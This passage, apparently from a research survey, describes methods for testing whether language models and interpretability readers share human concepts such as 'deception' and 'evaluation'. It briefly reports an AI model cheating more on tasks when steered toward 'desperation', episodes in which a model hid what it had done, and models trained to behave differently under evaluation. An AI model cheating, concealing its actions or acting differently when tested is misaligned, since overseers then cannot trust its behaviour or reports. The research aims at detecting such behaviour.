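Researchers could make the evaluation case easier to check by training a model to treat a chosen cue as a sign of a test. Devbunova mentions earlier work that trained a model to behave differently under evaluation. Researchers could then put the cue into an ordinary request, with no benchmark format, invented story or manipulation, and see whether the NLA's descriptions mention a test. They could also give the model an obvious benchmark question without the cue. If the descriptions mentioned a test only in the second case,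 "evaluation" would probably be a label for the benchmark format.

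## Comparing models' reports and categories with those of people

People can observe how long a model's answers are and how often it refuses requests, but not whether it believes it is being tested. For observable behavior, researchers can compare the model's description of itself with people's descriptions of it. They can also have people and models sort and rate the same things to find out whether they draw the same boundaries between categories.

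### A questionnaire written for language models

Many researchers have given models personality questionnaires written for people, usually about the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The scores are fairly stable but predict behavior poorly. One possible reason is that these traits describe how people differ from one another, and models may differ in other ways.

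Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation with 300 items about behavior particular to language models. Of these, 240 are statements such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and the model rates from 1 to 5 how well each one describes it. The other 60 are short scenarios with four possible responses. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

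Contreras then looked for statements whose ratings rose and fell together from model to model. This gave five scales, built from 100 of the statements:

- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment)
- guardedness (caution and refusing ambiguous requests)
- boldness (original and opinionated answers)
- verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers)

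To measure behavior, Contreras gave each model 20 ordinary requests five times, which produced 2,500 answers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged these answers on the five scales, skipping models from their own developers. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the answers. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
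|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The models described themselves very consistently, with correlations of at least 0.965 between the first 15 runs and the last 15. But the mean correlation between their self-descriptions and human ratings was only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

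Noise in the human ratings can't explain most of this. If two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the correlation between them can be at most about

√(r₁r₂)

For guardedness, the self-reports had a reliability of about 0.98 and the human ratings 0.62, so the correlation between them could have reached 0.78, but it was −0.14. Verbosity is a partial exception, since its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the maximum possible. However, that correlation's confidence interval includes zero, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

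### New traits, but the same English words

The result suggests that borrowed trait words are not the only cause of the gap. The statements cover behavior known to differ between models, such as refusing harmless requests, and the scales came from the models' own pattern of answers. If the Big Five were the only problem, these scales should have predicted behavior much better.

But Contreras used the same language to describe the new traits. One statement is about engaging with "uncomfortable or sensitive topics", and a model that counts only weapons and suicide as sensitive would rate itself differently from one that also counts taxes. Both ratings could be right given how each model uses the word. Correlations across models also can't detect a shift that all the models share, and neither can tests of measurement invariance.

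All three judges were also among the 25 models that described themselves. Their ratings of guardedness agreed fairly well with people's, so they seem to recognise caution in a transcript roughly as people do. For these three models, the gap is therefore less likely to come from a shifted sense of the words than from poor self-knowledge or a special way of answering surveys. This evidence is limited because the judges first saw four example ratings, which may have taught them the intended sense. A better test would have every model rate the same sample answers using the questionnaire's own statements, much as people rate anchoring vignettes.

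The format of the questions also matters. Ranking the models by their responses to statements and by their responses to scenarios about the same kinds of behavior gives unrelated orders, with a mean correlation of −0.067. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared self-reports on four traits with choices in scenarios built directly from the questionnaire statements, and the self-reports still predicted the choices poorly. Some of the disagreement is reasonable. A model may say that it recommends putting the other person's perspective first and still advise against this when that person's opinion is harmful. Most people would make the same exception, which the statement leaves out, so this disagreement isn't a sign that the model uses the words in a shifted sense.

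### Using models to check models

For responsiveness, the self-reports matched the model judges' ratings much better (0.53) than people's ratings (0.18), even though both groups rated the same kind of behavior. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't remove the agreement with the judges. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would conclude that it works. Adding more model judges and checking that they agree with one another wouldn't reveal the problem, because they could all share the same bias.

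Perhaps models share an idea of what a responsive assistant is like and use it both to describe themselves and to judge other models, while people have a different idea. If one quality explained all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-reports and people's scores should be at least the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation of 0.18 is lower, but with only 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for the use of five scales.

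Most of the apparent difference between how the judges and people use "verbose" may be noise. The judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, as if "verbose" simply meant "long", while people's ratings had a correlation of only 0.44. But the human ratings had a reliability of just 0.31, and correcting for this raises 0.44 to about 0.79. The same correction raises the 0.18 for responsiveness only to 0.26.

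### When the question changes the behavior

More specific questions can do better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in particular tasks, for example whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. The models then did the task in the same conversation. Across tasks on risk, honesty about confidence, and giving in to other people's opinions, the mean correlation between answers and behavior was 0.40, which is in the range found for people's intentions. Big Five questions reached at most 0.07 on these tasks. (On a fourth task, about implicit bias, models that reported stronger intentions to be unbiased showed more bias.)

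When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but the one for giving in to others fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. The models' answers about giving in were fairly similar in both conditions, but their behavior was not, so answering the questions had apparently influenced what they did next. If an auditor asks a model what it will do and then tests it in the same conversation, asking the question may therefore cause the behavior to match the answer.

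In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) looked for a similar effect inside the model. They held 100 conversations with each of eight open models and, after every answer, asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They also built a probe for each state by telling the model to act, for example, happy or sad, and comparing the activations from its responses.

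Any question, even one about the length of the last answer, moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Where ratings and probe scores were clearly related, the score from before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and the score at the start of the reply explained 13.6%. Steering along a probe's direction usually changed the rating as expected, so the ratings depend on these activations. But they mostly reflect the model's state after the question, and the auditor wants to know its state before the question.

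The ratings also didn't distinguish the four states. If "happy" in a rating meant what the happiness probe detects, the rating should follow that probe more closely than the other three. A rating was most strongly related to its own probe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and chance would give 8. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the happiness rating followed the interest probe (0.77) more closely than the happiness probe (0.10).

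That could be a shifted sense of "happy", or the probe's label may be misleading, since the probe was built from acted happiness. The model may also hardly be describing itself, because its ratings of its own state were related to its ratings of the user's state almost as strongly as to its ratings of "the assistant". The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading models.

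### Screening answers before interpreting them

Psychologists who use clinical personality tests first check whether someone has answered "true" to everything or denied every problem. If so, they don't interpret the rest of the answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, adapts these checks, called validity scales, to models' reports of confidence. Twenty models answered 452 two-choice questions and decided after each one whether to keep or withdraw their answer. Two of the measures are

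L = wrong answers kept / all wrong answers

F = correct answers withdrawn / all correct answers

A model that keeps every answer has an L of 1, and one that withdraws every answer has an F of 1. Neither model's decisions give any information about which answers are right. A model passes only if neither L nor F is extreme and it withdraws wrong answers measurably more often than correct ones.

Fifteen models passed, four had inconclusive results, and DeepSeek-R1 failed because it withdrew 95% of its correct answers. The verdicts are unstable. When Cacioli repeated the screening on random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. Also, at least 35 wrong answers are needed to show that a model keeps nearly all of them, and strong models make few mistakes.

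The screening in an earlier paper, *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026), needed correcting. Four models failed it, and DeepSeek-R1 appeared most confident when it was wrong. That pattern came from 71 questions the model had declined to answer, which the software had recorded as confident answers and the scoring had counted as errors. Anyone comparing a model's words with human usage could make the same mistake by treating a default value or a refusal as the model's judgment.

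Passing the screen doesn't show that a model uses words as people do. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 37% of its correct answers while also betting that they were correct. Few people would do both, so the model may have understood "withdraw" in an unusual way. Models may also use confidence ratings differently from people. In another test, models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the median model gave 90 or more on 91% of the questions. If a model never goes much lower, it may use 90 to express doubt, while a person would take 90 for near-certainty. When the line between low and high confidence was set at 50, 24 of 33 models failed the screen, but 28 or 29 passed when it was set between 90 and 95.

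### How models sort and rate things

Self-descriptions draw on both knowledge of words and knowledge of oneself. Questions about categories such as birds and furniture don't require self-knowledge. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used psychologists' data from the 1970s on 1,049 items in 34 categories, including people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

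Shani and colleagues grouped the items by the similarity of their representations in more than 40 models and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. They measured typicality by how close each item's embedding is to the embedding of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird". For most models, the correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. They conclude that models capture the broad boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure.

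Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They showed Llama 3 70B some descriptions paired with words, then gave it a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded the representation it formed before naming the thing. Similarities between these representations correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.776, compared with 0.464 for an older kind of word vector. Classifying objects by these representations put 90.6% of them in the right human category. The representations could also be used to predict people's ratings of features such as animals' speed, with a median correlation of 0.817 across 52 combinations of category and feature.

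The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A single word can be ambiguous and gives the model less context than a description that specifies one concept. But context can't be the whole explanation, since Shani and colleagues found even weaker typicality correlations in the layers that sorted items best. Their measure may be at fault, because a model can encode that robins are typical birds without storing "robin" close to "bird". Xu and colleagues compared objects with one another or placed them along a scale such as speed. For sorting, they assigned each object to an existing human category, which is easier than recovering the categories unaided. Applying both methods to the same items would show how much each difference matters.

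Even the favorable study found a gap between the model's representations and people's judgments. People looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's representations predicted 52.4% of their choices. Guessing would get 33%, and disagreement among people limits any method to about 68%. The predictions were worst when people had chosen by color or texture.

Neither study asked a model whether a word applies to an unusual case, so the models in both could have used words in a different sense from people. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer by comparing the proportions for which people and models use words such as "a few" and "most". Models trained to reason before answering ordered the words more like people do, but every model tested differed from people in the range of proportions a word covered and the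 proportions it fitted best.

### How much people differ from one another

A model whose answers differ from the average person's can still be using human concepts, because people differ from the average too. Marti, Wu and colleagues measured how much people differ in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023). They asked about 1,800 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, using ten animals and ten politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or politician, twice. Their two answers matched 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing.

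Marti and colleagues then grouped people who answered alike, using a statistical method that adds a group only if the extra group explains the answers better than random inconsistency does. They estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants each in the population. The chance that two people share a variant was about 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians. A second experiment, with questions such as whether a seal is graceful, gave similar numbers of groups.

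They also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across words. This figure is weaker evidence than the groups because it is hard to interpret. Two people answering these two-choice questions at random would also agree half the time, and simple agreement between pairs of people couldn't average as low as 33%.

These variants differ in what people associate with a word, but may not differ in what people apply it to. Two people can disagree about whether seals are graceful and still call the same animals seals. But *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) cites earlier research in which people, even experts, also agreed poorly about what falls under a concept and what defines it. Marti and colleagues note that people disagree more about unusual cases, which matter most for a shifted sense.

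Auditors can't rely on their own sense of what everyone means. Participants usually expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even when almost nobody did.

A sample of other models can't replace a sample of people. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of each of 20 categories. On average, the models' most common answer in a category made up 69% of their answers, while people's most common answer made up 36% of theirs. In the 14 categories with full human data, 92% of the models' usual answers had also been given by at least one person, but models and people had the same top answer in only five. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), which gave models the similarity questions from Marti and colleagues, concludes that training models to follow human preferences makes their concepts less diverse. A hundred models that agree about "deceive"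 may therefore all differ from people in the same way.

A model should count as mismatched only if it differs from people more than they differ from one another. Suppose that a share p of people say that a seller deceived the buyer. Two people picked at random disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

and a model that says yes disagrees with a share 1 − p of people. If p is 0.7, two people disagree 42% of the time, and the model disagrees with only 30% of them. A model that always sides with the majority will thus seem more typical than most people. An auditor should therefore compare each kind of case separately instead of relying on an overall score.

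Suppose 95% of people say that a seller who lied on an employer's orders deceived the buyer, and the model says the seller did not. Two randomly chosen people disagree about this case only 9.5% of the time, while the model disagrees with 95% of people. But each person in the other 5% also disagrees with 95% of people, so one case can't show that the model differs from everyone. The auditor needs to test several cases involving orders and count how often the model and each person go against the majority. If the model does so in all ten cases and no person does in more than three, the model's sense of "deceive" is outside the human range in that sample. If a small group of people answers exactly as the model does, the model has a minority human sense of the word, and an auditor who uses the word as the majority does would still misunderstand the model's answers.

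## A set of tests for concept mismatch, with a worked example

Comparing a model's verdicts with people's can show that a word's meaning has shifted, but not what the word now means or whether the shift comes from the model or the reader. Answering those questions takes several kinds of test. The proposed procedure below combines methods from fieldwork, survey research and experiments on models. Each part has some evidence behind it, but the combination is untested.

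1. Write down the human sense of the word and several rival meanings.
2. Find cases on which these meanings give different verdicts.
3. Ask people for their verdicts on the cases.
4. Ask the model or the reader for its verdicts, each in a fresh context.
5. Check what the model or the reader takes the word to imply.
6. Replace the word with a description of each candidate meaning, and see which description works.
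7. Alter the representation, and see whether the verdicts move as each meaning predicts.
8. Repeat the tests with an independent reader.

The auditor should write down what each meaning predicts before looking at the model's answers, because someone who looks at the answers first can nearly always find a meaning that fits them.

### Rival meanings and the cases that separate them

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, advise researchers to list what their definition excludes, along with two to five other explanations of the same results. For "deception", these explanations might include "says something false", "goes against an instruction", "plays a role" and "talks about lying". Texts that activate a representation unexpectedly, as "coffin" did for the coffee feature, are a better source of explanations than common human misunderstandings. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language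 Models* (2025) points out that people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways, which is why a short exam works for them. A model may misunderstand it in a way that no person would, so human misunderstandings are not enough.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) applies these first two steps to Anthropic's "emotion vectors", directions built from stories about 171 emotions. The "desperation" vector might represent something that works like desperation in the model, or it might represent a kind of situation, such as running out of options, that people describe in emotional language. Most published results fit both readings. For example, steering towards "desperation" made a model cheat more on its tasks, but an agent running out of options might also cheat.

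Peiris therefore looks for episodes on which the readings differ. She proposes running the emotion probes on tests in which Claude Mythos Preview hid what it had done. Anthropic's published analysis of these episodes used other tools. If the probes show no change while features for concealment are active, the emotion vectors miss what matters most in those episodes.

The most useful cases are often just outside the boundary of a concept. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tests mathematical concepts with minimal contrasts between an instance of a concept and an instance of only its parent concept, much like comparing a square with a rectangle that isn't square. The study also tested probes on a concept absent from their training. They could succeed only if the model represented "is an instance of" in the same way for every concept, and they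 scored 0.41 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. A probe that used only word counts scored 0.20 in the same kind of test, so the wording of the statements may have lowered the scores. A test of "deception" can use similar contrasts by pairing each lie with a false statement that isn't a lie.

People should write at least some of the cases. Language models wrote all the contrasting sentences for *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which warns that such sentences may reflect how models express a distinction rather than the distinction itself. The model under study is a particularly poor choice for writing them. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models had to edit a description of a person so that their own prediction of that person's income would change. They succeeded 97% of the time when any edit would do, but only 36% when they had to make the smallest edit possible.

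An auditor can estimate how much a case is worth before using it. Suppose that meaning A predicts a "yes" with probability a, and meaning B predicts it with probability b. If A is correct, the case will on average add

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

to the evidence for A over B, on the scale used in the worked example below. This is zero when the two meanings predict the same rate. It is about 1.14 when a is 0.60 and b is 0.05. Neuroscientists use a similar idea to compare theories of how neurons encode uncertainty. *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (2026) looks for the experiment in which two theories make the most different predictions.

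### Verdicts from people and from the reader

People's verdicts depend on how the question is asked. *The Truth about Lying*, by Turri and Turri, describes a story in which federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. Jacob tries to mislead them but accidentally tells the truth, because he is wrong about where she is. When participants could answer only yes or no, 78% judged that he had lied. When they could also say he had tried to lie and failed, only 5% said he had succeeded in lying. Researchers still disagree about which result reflects the ordinary meaning of "lie". An auditor who used the 5% as a human baseline but asked a reader the yes-or-no question could find a large mismatch even if the reader used "lie" exactly as people do.

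People also disagree about whether misleading truths are lies. *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment* (Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer, 2022) gives the example of Sally, who secretly smokes. When her husband finds an empty cigarette pack, she says, "Evelyn was here yesterday, and she is a smoker." Both parts are true, but the pack is Sally's. The researchers gave 400 participants 14 such stories, and the participants judged ten of the statements to be lies. In an earlier study with 20 participants, the average rating for 11 of 15 similar statements was on the "not a lie" side. Participants in both studies were asked about lying, and people may well call Sally's answer deceptive without calling it a lie, so an auditor testing "deceive" has to ask people about that word.

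Experts disagree too. For *DECOR* (2026), two researchers who specialise in deception by language models judged the same responses. They agreed on 97% of the responses about the economy but only 78% of those about education. A case that people disagree on provides little evidence about whether a reader's answer is wrong.

A model that lacks a fact can appear to disagree about what a word means. When Gupta and colleagues checked the 150 scenarios in a published deception benchmark, they found that 27 had at least one version without a necessary fact. In one, a client asks an assistant to show the tax authority a certificate for a charitable donation. The donation never happened, but only the grader's instructions include that fact, so a model that hands over the certificate isn't knowingly deceiving anyone.

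Cases about the model's own statements need evidence of what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asks a model the same multiple-choice question ten times without pressure and keeps the question only if all ten answers agree. It then adds a hint that pushes the model towards a different answer. *Did you lie?* (2026) notes that several different beliefs could produce the same behavior, so this procedure can't fully establish what the model believes.

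The auditor should also decide in advance what counts as a "yes". Gupta and colleagues used a language model to regrade one set of answers from 0 to 100, where low scores meant misaligned answers. The share of misaligned answers was 42% if a score of exactly 30 counted as low and 27% if it didn't.

### Implications, substitutions and interventions

A verdict alone doesn't always show whether a reader is using a word differently than people do or has the facts wrong. Suppose a reader reports "deception" for a seller who sincerely but wrongly says that a car's brakes work. Using the same activation, the auditor can ask the reader whether the seller knew about the fault. If it answers yes, it has probably misread the situation; if it answers no, it seems to apply "deception" to innocent errors. The auditor can also ask whether anyone ended up with a false belief and whether anyone wanted that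 to happen.

Another check compares a reader's reports with people's verdicts on several words. For example, its reports of deception should match people's verdicts about deception better than their verdicts about falsehood. Psychologists similarly expect a measure of depression to relate more closely to depression than to anxiety, a requirement that *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) calls discriminant validity.

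In the substitution step, the auditor replaces "deceives" in a description with "tries to make someone believe something false" and then with "says something false". The test is whether each version lets someone predict what the model is processing or what it will do, much as plug-in evaluation tests a description of a new word. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) provides a way to score such predictions. A judge answers a question that distinguishes a text from a similar one. The judge sees the matching explanation, no explanation, or a near-miss explanation. If L is the judge's prediction error in each condition, then

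gain = L(none) − L(matching)

penalty = L(near miss) − L(none)

The difference in error between the near-miss and matching explanations is the sum of two parts: the gain from the matching explanation and the harm from the near miss, each measured against no explanation. Suppose the judge's error is 0.60 with the matching explanation, 0.69 with none and 1.20 with the near miss. The total difference is 0.60, of which 0.09 is gain and 0.51 is harm. The matching explanation hardly helped, and the difference arose mainly because the near miss misled the judge. An auditor who looked only at the total would overrate the matching explanation.

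To alter the representation, the auditor needs a direction for each condition that the rival meanings disagree about. In one set of stories, the seller could always say that the brakes work, with the stories differing only in whether the seller knows that the brakes are faulty. The average difference in activations gives a direction for knowledge. In a second set, the seller could always sincerely believe that the brakes work, with the stories differing only in whether the brakes do work, which gives a direction for falsehood. If "deception" has its human sense, adding the knowledge direction to an honest mistake should make the reader report deception more often. If it means "says something false", adding the falsehood direction to an honest, true statement should have that effect.

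The two directions must first be distinguishable. *From Stories to Features* (2026) checked this by dividing the stories for each of 1,036 concepts into two halves and building a direction from each half. In all three models tested, the distance from a concept's direction to that of the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise in the concept's own direction.

A reader might also report the knowledge direction only because the auditor has just added it. The auditor should therefore check the model's own behavior, for example whether it now warns the buyer about the brakes.

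The last step is to repeat the tests with an independent reader that learned from different examples.

### What each test detects and misses

Some forms of mismatch need additional tests. For example, a feature that merges two concepts may pass every test about sales, and the mismatch may appear only when the model reads a text about something else.

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
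|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on cases where the candidate meanings disagree | A sense that is too broad or too narrow, or that tracks a different property | Any rival that nobody thought of |
| Questions about implications | A sense with different conditions from the human one | A shift that affects the related words as well |
| Substituting a description | A label that leaves out a condition or adds one | A wrong description with the same measured effect |
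| Altering the representation | A label for something the model doesn't use, or for only part of a split concept | Differences between meanings that predict the same changes |
| Texts on unrelated subjects | Two human concepts merged in one representation | A merger with a subject that nobody tried |
| An independent reader | A convention peculiar to the first reader | A shift that both readers learned |
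| Repeated attempts to label a stable representation | A possible concept with no human word | An ordinary concept that the labellers don't know |

Several of these tests require human verdicts. Without them, an auditor could show that two readers use "deception" differently, but not which of them, if either, uses it as people do.

### Controls

A test result means little until the auditor knows what the same test produces when there is nothing to find.

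The usual control for steering is a random direction of the same strength. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tested 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 36, 30 and 20 of them, respectively, changed the model's output enough to pass the test for a causal effect. None of them produced the assistant-like voices that some real features produced. Because a visible change alone is weak evidence, an auditor should predict what kind of change a direction will cause.

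*SteerCheck* (2026) uses three kinds of control direction. One kind is completely random. Another is random but stays within the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. The third starts from the same pairs of examples as the real direction. If pair i has the difference dᵢ, the real direction is the average of the n differences, and the control is

(1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ

where each εᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. This control uses the same texts and the same calculation but scrambles which member of each pair has the label. A direction that works no better than these controls has not earned its label, although a scrambled direction can still happen to point partly the same way as the real one.

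Auditors should also swap the answer codes. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering had an average effect of 4.94 standard deviations relative to random directions with the original codes, and no effect on average with the codes reversed. The steering may have favored an answer code as much as a meaning. Auditors can detect this kind of effect by having "A" stand for "deception" in half the trials and "no deception" in the other half.

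For descriptions, the equivalent control is shuffled evidence, which set the floor for the scores in Denamganaï's lineups of true and false accounts.

A reader may also be recovering only the text around an activation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions reveal facts such as an essay writer's native language. For comparison, the researchers give a language model the essay itself and ask for the same fact in 32 different ways, since one poor phrasing could make the text seem less informative than it is.

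Simple word statistics can be mistaken for a concept. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines evidence that models represent emotions. That evidence came from stories that never name the emotion. Researchers recreated this kind of story and averaged ordinary word vectors, without having a language model read the story in context. The averages distinguished each of 12 emotions from the others with a score of 0.84 to 0.88. If word vectors separate the cases for "deception" as well as the reader does, the cases are too easy.

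Changing a prompt's wording can reverse a finding. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, one Qwen model reproduced an earlier result about noticing injected concepts when the prompt stated the setup as an instruction, but not when the prompt explained it as a conversation. An auditor should ask each question in several ways and report how much the answers vary.

Paraphrases in the same language may not be enough, because a "deception" feature that passes every test in English could still fail to respond to a lie in Serbian. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, studied features that responded to the same sentences in English and Russian and had labels about the sentences' content, such as "political leaders". At a late layer, the features failed to respond to 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of the same sentences in Serbian written in Latin letters, and 34.6% of those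 in Cyrillic, although one script converts exactly into the other. A more general feature may sometimes have responded instead. The labels did not indicate where the features would fail.

### A worked example

Everything in this example is invented. An auditor wants to know whether a reader uses "deception" in its human sense or to mean "says something false". The auditor writes 40 short stories, ten of each kind:

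- intended lies, such as a seller who knows that the brakes are faulty and says that they work
- honest mistakes, such as a seller who says the same thing and believes it
- fiction, such as a novelist who writes that dragons live in Wales
- misleading truths, such as a seller who says that the brakes passed last year's inspection and doesn't mention that they failed yesterday

The model processes each story separately, and the auditor asks the reader, "Is anyone deceiving someone?"

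| Kind of case | "Yes" rate under the human sense | "Yes" rate under "says something false" | Reader's "yes" answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended lies | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9 |
| Honest mistakes | 0.05 | 0.60 | 6 |
| Fiction | 0.10 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Misleading truths | 0.80 | 0.15 | 2 |

The rates for the human sense come from asking people the same question about the same stories. The other rates are estimates of how this reader would answer if it used the shifted sense. Every honest mistake includes a false statement, so a perfect reader using that sense would answer "yes" to all of them. The estimate is 0.60 because this reader might sometimes miss a falsehood that nobody in the story knows about. The auditor could estimate such rates by asking the reader "Does anyone say something false?" about a separate set of stories.

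To compare the two senses, the auditor calculates how probable the reader's answers are under each. For one kind of case, let s be the rate under the shifted sense, h the rate under the human sense, and k the number of "yes" answers out of n. The log likelihood ratio is

k ln(s/h) + (n − k) ln((1 − s)/(1 − h))

A positive number favors the shifted sense, and a negative number favors the human one. The four kinds of case give:

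- Intended lies: 9 ln(0.95/0.95) + 1 ln(0.05/0.05) = 0
- Honest mistakes: 6 ln(0.60/0.05) + 4 ln(0.40/0.95) = 14.9 − 3.5 = 11.4
- Fiction: 7 ln(0.70/0.10) + 3 ln(0.30/0.90) = 13.6 − 3.3 = 10.3
- Misleading truths: 2 ln(0.15/0.80) + 8 ln(0.85/0.20) = −3.3 + 11.6 = 8.2

The last sum uses unrounded numbers. The total is about 30. If the cases are independent, the answers are about ten trillion (e³⁰) times as probable under the shifted sense as under the human one.

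The ordinary lies don't help distinguish the two senses, because both predict the same rate for them. An auditor who tested only lies would have found the reader right nine times out of ten.

### How much the assumptions matter

The odds of ten trillion to one shouldn't be taken literally, because they depend on the invented rates and on the assumption that the 40 cases are independent. Independence here means that, once the sense of the word is fixed, one answer gives no further information about another. Ten stories about used cars with small changes of wording would break this assumption, because if the reader misunderstood one, it would probably misunderstand the others in the same way.

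A rough correction is to divide the result by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of cases of each kind and ρ is the correlation between answers to cases of the same kind. When ρ is 1, the ten cases of each kind count as one. The table shows the effect of this correction and of two other changes, each made separately.

| Assumption | Log likelihood ratio | Odds in favor of the shifted sense |
|---|---|---|
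| As in the example | 30.0 | Ten trillion to 1 |
| People call only 30% of the misleading truths deception | 21.9 | 3 billion to 1 |
| A reader with the human sense would guess at random half the time | 10.6 | 40,000 to 1 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 8.1 | 3,300 to 1 |
| ρ = 1 | 3.0 | 20 to 1 |

Guessing is a particular concern because readers often miss facts that people can see in the text. Random guesses pull every rate towards 0.5, but the reader answered "yes" to seven of the ten fictional cases and only two of the ten misleading truths. Its rates are therefore on the opposite side of 0.5 from the human ones, which we would not expect from guessing alone. Using varied stories with different subjects matters more here than using more stories, because correlation between cases weakens the evidence most.

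Assuming a rate of exactly 0 or 1 can also ruin the calculation. If the auditor had assumed that the shifted sense always gives a "yes" for honest mistakes, the reader's four "no" answers would have ruled that sense out.

The likelihood ratio compares only the two senses on the list. The true meaning could be a third one. For example, the auditor had to make clear that the honest seller was wrong, so the story says that the brakes are faulty and also that the seller says they work. The reader may be reacting to this contradiction in the text. "Contains a contradiction" and "says something false" would then predict much the same answers to all of these stories. A character who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, in a story that never mentions the real capital, would separate them. So would a story in which two witnesses contradict each other and nobody claims to know who is right.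 (One of the witnesses must be wrong, so the question about that story should concern a particular witness whose statement is true.)

If the new cases also favor "says something false", the auditor still has to find out whether the shift comes from the model or the reader. The auditor can ask the model directly about the same stories, test the reader on another model, and test another reader on this model. If only the first reader labels honest mistakes as deception, it probably learned the word incorrectly.

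### When no listed meaning fits

Real results can be messier than the invented ones. Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes on honest replies from a Llama model. Both flagged 87% to 100% of the replies in which the model was sarcastic, played a game of "wrong answers only", or recited a liar's line as an actor. "Says something false" would explain this, but not why the probes flagged fewer than 36% of the replies in which the model translated or paraphrased a liar's line. "Plays a role" explains that difference, but not why the probes also flagged fewer than 36% of the replies in which the model posed as an alien.

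A combination of the two might work, since the alien was sometimes right. In one published example, it correctly names Russia as the largest country. But when the model played a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of its replies and the other 4%, so no single meaning is likely to fit both.

An auditor with results like these can narrow the claim. If a reader responds reliably to statements the model believes are false, the auditor can report that and drop the word "deception". *Telling FIBS* tests its probes on such falsehoods. Smith and colleagues also consider known falsehoods as a substitute target and suggest that a detector for them would catch all strategic deception, but it would miss misleading truths, which deceive people without a false statement. An auditor who narrows the claim therefore has to state what it leaves out. Natarajan and colleagues likewise recommend that organisations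 choose the type of deception that worries them most and match the probe to it.

If no narrower English phrase fits, the auditor can define a new term, such as deception_M, but a definition in words may not be enough. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) identifies 65 concepts that descriptions could only partly convey from one model to another. In earlier studies, people had labelled examples of 37 of these concepts, including parody, and they agreed at least moderately well on 76% of them. So people can share a concept even when it is hard for models to convey in words.

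The entry for deception_M should therefore include the cases themselves, the rate of "yes" answers for each kind, and the effects of strengthening or weakening the representation. It should also name the model, the layer and the reader. Someone who has never seen the term can then use the recorded cases to predict new ones, and those predictions test the definition.

Adding a term can change how useful the other terms are. *Concept frustration* (2026) describes two models that used human concepts to detect sarcasm in news headlines, but one model lacked a relevant concept that the other had. In the model with that concept, the remaining concepts fit the features of a sparse autoencoder better. An auditor who introduces deception_M should therefore retest neighboring terms such as "persuasion" and "fiction".

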